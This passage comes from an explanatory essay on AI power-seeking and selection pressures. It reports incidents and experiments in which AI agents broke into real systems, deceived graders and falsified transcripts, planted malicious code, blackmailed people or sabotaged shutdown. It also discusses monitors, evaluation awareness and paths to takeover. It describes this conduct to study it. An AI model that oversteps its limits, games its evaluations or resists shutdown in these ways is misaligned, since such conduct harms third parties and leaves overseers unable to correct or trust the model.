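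Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, so that systems gain nothing by fooling human judges. He acknowledges that systems might still exploit flaws in the criteria. This seems a bigger problem than he allows, since the tests that Anthropic's coding model learned to cheat on in 2025 were automatic. Many of the qualities people most want in an AI system, such as honesty about its own mistakes, are also hard to score without human judgement.

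Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tested how accurate evaluators would need to be. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, each with a test score and a true value to the world. Models with better scores left more descendants. A belief counted as deceptive if it scored well but did harm. When scores were unrelated to true value, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from about a quarter to 35 per cent, because selection removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. When scores tracked true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Even with a correlation of 0.8, some runs ended with deceptive beliefs established throughout the population.

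Better evaluators reduced deception but also lowered the models' scores. Tests that changed to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on their own, and lowered the models' true value. When Eicher combined better evaluators and changing tests with mutation, the deceptive share fell by nearly nine percentage points without lowering scores. The simulation represents these beliefs as separate items with fixed effects, so it cannot represent a model that understands its tests and plans around them.

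### Would dependence make machines kind?

In the same 1863 letter in which he proposed destroying every machine, Butler thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine whether dependence would lead selection to favour kindness. If one AI lineage spends resources on helping people, and people prosper and support all AI systems equally, its rivals share the benefit without spending anything themselves, so selection works against the helpful lineage. Selection favours helping only if people give more support to the systems that helped them.

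In the model, an instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either uses some of its resources to serve people, such as by maintaining infrastructure, or uses all of them to copy itself. Each lineage has a heritable trait, f, the share of its instances that help people.

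Instances in a lineage share software and hardware, so one fault can disable them all. People then restore some of them and can favor the helpful ones. A helpful lineage therefore grows somewhat less in normal times but recovers better after a disaster.

Selection favours the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth:

I(f) = (1 − p) × log[f·a + (1 − f)·b] + p × log[f·a′ + (1 − f)·b′]

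Here p is the probability of a shock, a and b are the growth factors of helpful and self-directed instances in normal periods, and a′ and b′ are their growth factors in shocks. The logarithm appears because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that falls to zero in any period dies out, however high its average growth was.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an extreme example. In 80 per cent of generations, only copies that complete a task reproduce, and in the rest, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A single copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses the task, but a lineage in which every copy did so would die out in the first generation that required following the rule. The lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although each copy then has only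 a 68 per cent chance of reproducing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Normal periods have a probability of 0.9, and in them helpful instances multiply by 1.5 and self-directed ones by 2. Shocks have a probability of 0.1, and in them the factors are 0.6 and 0.1, because people mostly restore the helpful instances. The growth rule becomes:

I(f) = 0.9 × log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × log(0.1 + 0.5f)

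At the maximum, the growth lost in normal periods by adding slightly more help exactly balances the growth gained in shocks:

0.9 × 0.5 / (2 − 0.5f) = 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5f)

The solution is f = 0.22, so selection favours a lineage in which 22 per cent of instances help people.

| Helpful share | Normal period | Shock | Simple average | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
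| 22% | 1.89 | 0.21 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

The entirely self-directed lineage has the highest simple average, but the mixed lineage grows faster in the long run and would typically be about ten times as large after 100 periods.

If people become careless and restore many self-directed instances too, those instances' factor in shocks rises from 0.1 to 0.35, and the favoured helpful share falls to zero. Helpful instances still do better in shocks, but the difference no longer makes up for what they lose in normal periods.

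### Accurate targeting and limited autonomy

Two further quantities determine whether helping survives. Targeting accuracy, s, is the probability that people restore a helpful instance, and they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The autonomy ratio, h, is the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it. If c is the fraction of normal growth that helping costs, the favoured share is:

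f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Negative results count as zero, and results above 1 count as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is larger when self-directed instances also get restored or when the lineage can repair itself. Selection favours some help only if accuracy is above one threshold and autonomy is below another:

s > [p + (1 − p)c(1 + h)] / [2p + (1 − p)c]

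h < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the worked example, helping reduces growth by a quarter, and AI systems cannot restore themselves. Helping then persists only if accuracy is at least about 76 per cent. People begin at 86 per cent, but carelessness lowers this to 63 per cent. Even with perfect accuracy, helping would disappear once the lineage's ability to restore itself reached 44 per cent of people's. Lo and Zhao calculate that this limit is about 20 per cent if shocks occur in 2 per cent of generations and helping reduces growth by 10 per cent.

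Selection can itself push a lineage over the autonomy limit. Once self-repair gives more protection than helping people does for the same resources, the favoured lineage switches to self-repair and stops helping entirely. A growing AI population can also cross the limit without any new technology, because a fixed amount of human repair work is spread over more instances.

Butler's conjecture therefore holds only if people know which machines have been kind and the machines continue to need people. People can also reward helpful instances in normal times, without waiting for disasters. If the rewards outweigh what an instance loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. To some extent this already happens, since companies run more copies of the models that customers pay for. But customers may also pay for services that harm other people.

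### How much help would people need?

Selection favours the share of helpful instances that is best for AI growth, which may be too small for people. In the model, human population growth is:

growth without AI + influence of AI × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

The influence of AI increases as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If it can increase without limit, people need the share of AI instances that help them to be greater than harm/(benefit + harm). Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a helpful instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm. People then need more than a third of instances to help, so the 22 per cent in the worked example is too low.

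The human population shrinks to zero only if AI systems can also grow quickly without humans restoring them. If the systems depend completely on humans for restoration, human decline leaves them less able to recover from shocks. Their numbers and influence then fall, and the human population can recover. Complete dependence would therefore give people some protection even from unkind AI systems.

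If AI systems can restore themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and people reached a secure position within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. Early shocks helped people by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still increasing, and with it people's ability to reward helpful systems.

They also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI systems depended entirely on people for restoration. Selection favoured giving people enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them. When people also gave helpful instances a reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth, the figure rose to 36 per cent. With more favourable ranges for shocks, cost, accuracy and the amount of help people need, it rose to 99.7 per cent. These figures are not estimates of humanity's chances, because nobody knows the real values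 and the results depend heavily on the chosen ranges.

### Who would do the checking?

Finding out which systems are really helpful takes time and money. In the model, some people check before restoring an AI system and others restore systems without checking. If everyone benefits equally from better-behaved AI, those who check are worse off than those who don't, so checking gradually disappears and AI systems stop helping. Restoring only the helpful systems is therefore a public good, like clean air, which people can enjoy without contributing to it.

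If people who check AI systems keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. AI systems then become more helpful, and checking becomes more worthwhile. If too few people check, AI systems have no reason to be helpful and nobody gains by checking.

Lo and Zhao assume that people inherit the habit of checking and spread it by having more children, which is not very realistic. Companies, insurers and governments would do most of the checking, and taxes could pay for it, as they do for food inspection. But companies would still face a free-rider problem, since a firm that audits its AI supplier bears the whole cost while its competitors also get a better-behaved system.

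### Why strict penalties can favour appearances

People could also punish self-directed systems directly by denying them computing power. The model compares four kinds of lineage under such a policy. Compliant systems help people, and self-directed ones do not. Display systems are self-directed but use resources to appear helpful, and escape systems use resources to copy themselves outside human control. In this example, complying reduces growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the compliant and self-directed systems. The table gives each lineage's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or any penalties.

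| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

With a mild penalty, the self-directed lineage does best because getting caught does it little harm. With a severe penalty, compliant systems are set back badly whenever evaluators misjudge them, while display systems always pass. Real compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

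The upper limit exists because evaluators sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. If they misjudged only 5 per cent of systems instead of 10, compliance would grow fastest even under the maximum penalty. But if appearing helpful took less effort than being helpful, no penalty would make compliance the fastest-growing strategy. Developers would therefore do better to make tests more accurate and harder to fake than to make punishments harsher.

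### Testing the assumptions

In Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence, each lineage has a fixed helpful share. Only the relative sizes of the lineages change, and this can be very slow. In their simulations of what happens after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach its long-run helpful share. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that would take several centuries, and developers will redesign their systems many times before then.

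*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) drops this assumption of fixed inheritance. It measures how many generations a population takes to remove 99 per cent of the loss of growth caused by a change in its environment. In the paper's simulations, this took about 145 generations with fixed inheritance, 22 when systems could pass on what they had learned, and about six when they could also generate and test changes to themselves. Real AI systems might therefore change far faster than the model of coexistence implies.

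Faster change is not necessarily safer, because if the evaluators' target is wrong, more searching makes the system reach the wrong behaviour sooner. In an experiment called the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrote their own code, and people measured whether they falsely claimed to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that exposed such claims. Brennan and colleagues also find that systems can learn good conduct and pass it on, but that later training that rewards only task completion can undo it. Good conduct is harder to undo when systems have had longer experience of it.

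In Harris's tree, programs cannot merge or borrow code from other branches, although real developers often do both with their code. A method of deceiving evaluators could spread from one lineage to another this way, and so could a method of preventing that deception.

Harris also assumes that people always decide which AI systems get computing power. If systems could earn money or take over other people's computers, objective criteria would do little good, because systems that failed the tests could still get resources elsewhere. Lo and Zhao do consider what happens when human control ends. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent and people restore systems indiscriminately. After one human generation, or 50 AI generations, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

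The most serious limitation of these models may be that they leave out deliberate planning. Programs in Harris's model cannot adjust their designs in response to what people do. Instances in Lo and Zhao's model choose independently, so a lineage can reduce its risk through a mixture of behaviour. They show that if all the copies in a lineage act together, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In their worked example, it would favour no helpfulness, since an entirely self-directed lineage grows by 1.48 per period and an entirely helpful one by 1.37. Copies of one AI model share their training and could easily reach the same decision.

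A system that planned ahead would not have to wait for selection either. It could help people while it needed them to restore it, then stop helping once it could restore itself.

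## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the question?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an intrusion into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The agents made plans and negotiated with one another, behavior that the mathematical models of AI evolution leave out. They also left long written records of their reasoning, which are some of the best evidence available on whether AI systems seek power and why.

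### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each received software with a particular weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

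Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. These included each agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

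On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents almost immediately worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the grader. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

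The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project because some agents hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. When one of them found a way in on 11 July, hundreds left other work to join it. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. It reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the company's public models or datasets. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

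### What were the agents trying to achieve?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
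| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had joined the attack.

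An agent can break a rule to finish a task without having any general interest in power. For example, it might break into a company's computers to cheat on a test and have no use for them afterwards. An agent seeks power as a general means if it gathers access or resources because they will probably be useful whatever it does next. It seeks power for its own sake if it would want control even when control served no other goal.

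Nearly all of the 100 agents were trying to pass the test. But two thirds of them also sought infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever access and information might help the group. Agents with different tasks came to seek the same few things, as instrumental convergence predicts. Neither investigation describes an agent that valued power for its own sake or wanted to govern anybody. The agents also sought far less power than Carlsmith's argument requires.

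Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help others. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left and pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant to stop early, but agreed after reasoning that its "utility" was perhaps already near zero. A survival instinct would have prevented the agents from volunteering, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on one. If an agent keeps running only to finish a task, it loses little by stopping when the task is hopeless.

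It is harder to explain why agents helped others with unrelated tasks. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes that unauthorised communication began when this training affected agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, the agents had learned to cooperate more broadly than their developers intended, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation. They helped their own group and attacked outsiders, much like the chimpanzees Hendrycks describes.

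Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. This fits Dung's point about the amoralist that an agent can state a moral objection correctly without acting on it.

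The agents showed more interest in deceiving the grader than in deceiving people. At least 20 per cent of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified output. The investigators found only small tests of falsification, though they could not rule out subtler cases. Lo and Zhao cite the episode to support their argument that strict but imperfect evaluation can favour systems that only appear to comply. The agents did expect a strict evaluator and did try to fake compliance. But Lo and Zhao's compliant systems can always complete their tasks honestly, whereas many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

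OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. The training process then reinforced these habits, although OpenAI did not want them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this finding. OpenAI could have noticed sooner, because one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May.

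OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym if it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100, even though the model itself was unchanged. This result suggests that the agents had no fixed determination to break into things, but also that their restraint depended heavily on their circumstances.

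### Incidents involving Claude

Anthropic's Claude models have also attacked real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

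Anthropic judged that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models kept to their assigned tasks and did not pursue goals of their own, and that one stopped its attack.

A more disturbing case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Instead, it tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by a real developer, and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten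 of 122 attempts by seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts. That one model did much worse than the others under similar conditions suggests that such behaviour depends on how developers train a model and is not an automatic result of greater capability.

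Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder actions. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam.

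Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is weak evidence of a desire for power, but better evidence that models treat some limits as obstacles. People who want to keep control of a system need it to respect limits even when they get in the way of its work.

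### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

Simulations a year earlier had produced more dramatic behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model that managed a company's email discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

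Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler experiment in the same year. While a model worked through a series of easy mathematics problems, a message warned it that the computer would shut down before the task was finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), when they told it that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage disappeared. Palisade later found that several newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. These results fit Omohundro's chess robot better than they fit a fear of death,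 since shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing its problems.

Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim to have eliminated the behaviour. The company believes the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. However, in a follow-up to the 2025 study, Anthropic found new kinds of misconduct in simulations. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Some did so to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. Developers can evidently train away a known failure, but this does not show that the underlying tendency is gone.

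UK AISI tested whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no unprompted sabotage by any model in the study. It also gave models work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

### When a model knows that it is being tested

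Some measurements on the newest models look reassuring. In November 2026, Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

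In a separate test for UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The ability to recognise a test is called *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could exploit this ability by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or by seeming safer and more cooperative than it is.

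The 96 per cent figure makes the 3.1 per cent figure harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that both described the same 1,000 cases. The model would break out of the sandbox in 31 of them, and in 40 it would not consider that it might be in a test. If the 31 violations were spread evenly, the model would misbehave in about 3 per cent of the cases where it did not suspect a test. If all 31 fell among those 40 cases, it would misbehave in 78 per cent of them. The overall rate is the same either way, but a model that fit the second case would be far more dangerous in ordinary use, where it would suspect a test less often.

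Some direct evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so the comparison does not prove that they caused the difference.

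A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the UK institute's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A low rate of misconduct in tests might therefore understate the rate in real use if a model behaves well when it thinks someone is watching, or overstate it if the model behaves badly when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

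Developers have not yet shown which effect is larger in the newest models. Anthropic studied the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test influenced a substantial choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the published results and found little information on whether this influence made the model's behaviour better or worse.

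An outside reviewer, METR (2026), mostly agreed with Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the July incident. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in its models, but lists as a limitation that Anthropic may have underestimated their awareness of being tested.

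The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is still some evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 often misbehaved even though it could also suspect that it was being tested, so the newer model at least behaves well in conditions where the older one did not. But we cannot assume that the improvement would be as large in real use.

### Do these tests show what they seem to show?

Some critics think researchers read too much into such experiments. In the 1970s, several groups tried to teach human language to apes and reported striking examples of apes combining signs in meaningful ways. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned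 goals. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They want AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

The blackmail test is easy to criticise on these grounds. The scenario was designed so that the same few emails presented a secret affair, an imminent shutdown and a shortage of other options. A language model trained on many stories with this plot may simply be continuing another one. Anthropic's own explanation, that the model learned the behaviour from writing about evil AI, supports this criticism and fits Boudry's view that apparent deception by language models imitates human deceivers.

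A model that plays a villain while it has access to email can do the same damage as one with a harmful aim of its own. The difference matters more for predicting when a model will misbehave. If a model blackmails people only because a scenario resembles a thriller, it should rarely do so in an ordinary office, whereas a model with a stable aim of its own would look for opportunities anywhere. An experimenter could test this by making the scenario less like a thriller, keeping the incentives the same, and checking whether the misconduct declined.

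The events of 2026 are much harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the servers they attacked were real. The same is true of Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it sincerely thought its victims were simulated. They asked the model directly whether attacking would harm real people, and it frequently attacked in situations where it answered yes. They found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

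The objection that models merely pursue the task they were given is stronger, and the new evidence mostly supports it as a description of their behavior. Impossible tasks caused much of the Hugging Face incident. In another UK AISI test, the institute had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. The Decoder reports that every leading model in that study tried to cheat on the security tests, and that models rarely admitted it when asked.

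This objection is only partly reassuring, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is also just pursuing the task it was given. The risk depends on how far a system will go before it stops, and in 2026 some agents went as far as breaking into another company. Still, task-driven misconduct is easier to correct than a lasting desire for power, because developers can remove impossible tasks and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, similar incidents should become rarer even as models become more capable.

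Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of anecdotes also applies to some of the newer work. The table of motives above relies on an AI system's interpretation of what other AI systems wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acts. OpenAI's comparison is better evidence because it varied the safeguards on the same model and measured the result.

### Can AI systems help to correct such behaviour?

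The abilities that make agents persistent also make them useful for research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

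This supports the view that developers can domesticate AI systems, since it could make corrections much faster and cheaper. It applies most clearly to failures that people have already identified and can score. But an automated researcher may optimise for the score itself, so if a measure of honesty is flawed, it could find a method that raises the score without making the model more honest. The models were also small, and less able than the leading ones to recognise that they were being tested.

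AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked them to choose between the two in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models did no better than chance, and one of them did worse. People still have to decide which failures to look for, including any that a model hides when it suspects it is being tested.

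## Could an AI system that sought control succeed?

The agents that broke into OpenAI's network in July 2026 did not keep their access. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). To gain lasting control, a system would have to keep its access to computers after people noticed, and then use that access to control things people cannot simply switch off.

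### What turns intelligence into power

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising his essay for Time). Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. Software can also run very fast and is easy to copy, and neither advantage depends on skill.

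An AI system's speed helps most where thinking is the slow part of a job. A fast system might write a year's worth of code in a day, but a clinical trial or a construction project would take about as long as before.

A trained model is easy to copy, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems could come to far outnumber people. But every copy needs hardware to run on, and the most capable models need many specialised chips in data centres that people own, repair and supply with electricity.

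Copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than human conspirators, who have different interests and sometimes betray each other. The agents in the July incident coordinated in large numbers but left long records of their plans, so to succeed, a system would also need Irving's third skill, concealment.

Hacking could bring an AI system money, information and more computers. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that the difficulty for defenders has shifted from finding flaws to repairing them fast enough. Skill at finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has repaired.

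Persuasion matters because a system without a body needs people to act for it. It could pay them, deceive them or convince them that its cause was just. Winning over one lonely user would probably be much easier than winning over an army's officers, who consult each other and work under rules that require several people to approve a dangerous order.

All these advantages ultimately depend on physical industry, which people still run. A system that killed everyone would have to operate the power stations, mines and chip factories itself, so it would need a large robotic workforce first. A takeover that kept people at work would need far fewer robots. Because of this dependence on industry, a system that planned well might wait for people to build whatever it lacked.

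### The intelligence explosion

A system would not need to wait if it could become vastly more capable before anyone responded. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design even better machines, and he called the result an *intelligence explosion*.

Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if each gain in research ability produces a further gain at least as large in percentage terms. If each 10 per cent gain in a system's ability at AI research leads to another 10 per cent gain, 50 rounds multiply its ability by about 117. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) similarly argues that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever becoming more than twice as intelligent.

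The philosopher Toby Ord examines the mathematics. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, economists often describe the feedback with one equation, in which A is the system's capability:

increase in A per unit of time = k × A^r

If r is 1, growth is exponential, so A doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Nobody expects a real system to reach infinity, but the equation might describe much of its growth.

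One way to estimate r is to let A stand for efficiency, the amount of AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. Then r = 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra research comes from extra researchers. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.7, doubling efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent when β is 0.5 but lowers it by about 13 per cent when β is 0.9.

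Ord thinks this equation leaves out an important factor, the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the *generation time*. The equation treats feedback as continuous, but real improvements arrive in rounds. He discusses an example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, in which AI systems work on making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no round can be shorter than a month, at most 48 rounds fit into that time, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

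Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of AI improvement takes. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and designing a better method for the main stage of training takes months. Developers can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone probably won't keep improving it for long. He finds it plausible that growth in AI capabilities would accelerate as machines took over from human researchers, settle at a much faster exponential rate than before, and then flatten. The available chips, algorithms or training data might halt growth far below the limits of intelligence. Even if growth stopped early, AI systems could end up far more capable than people.

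### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

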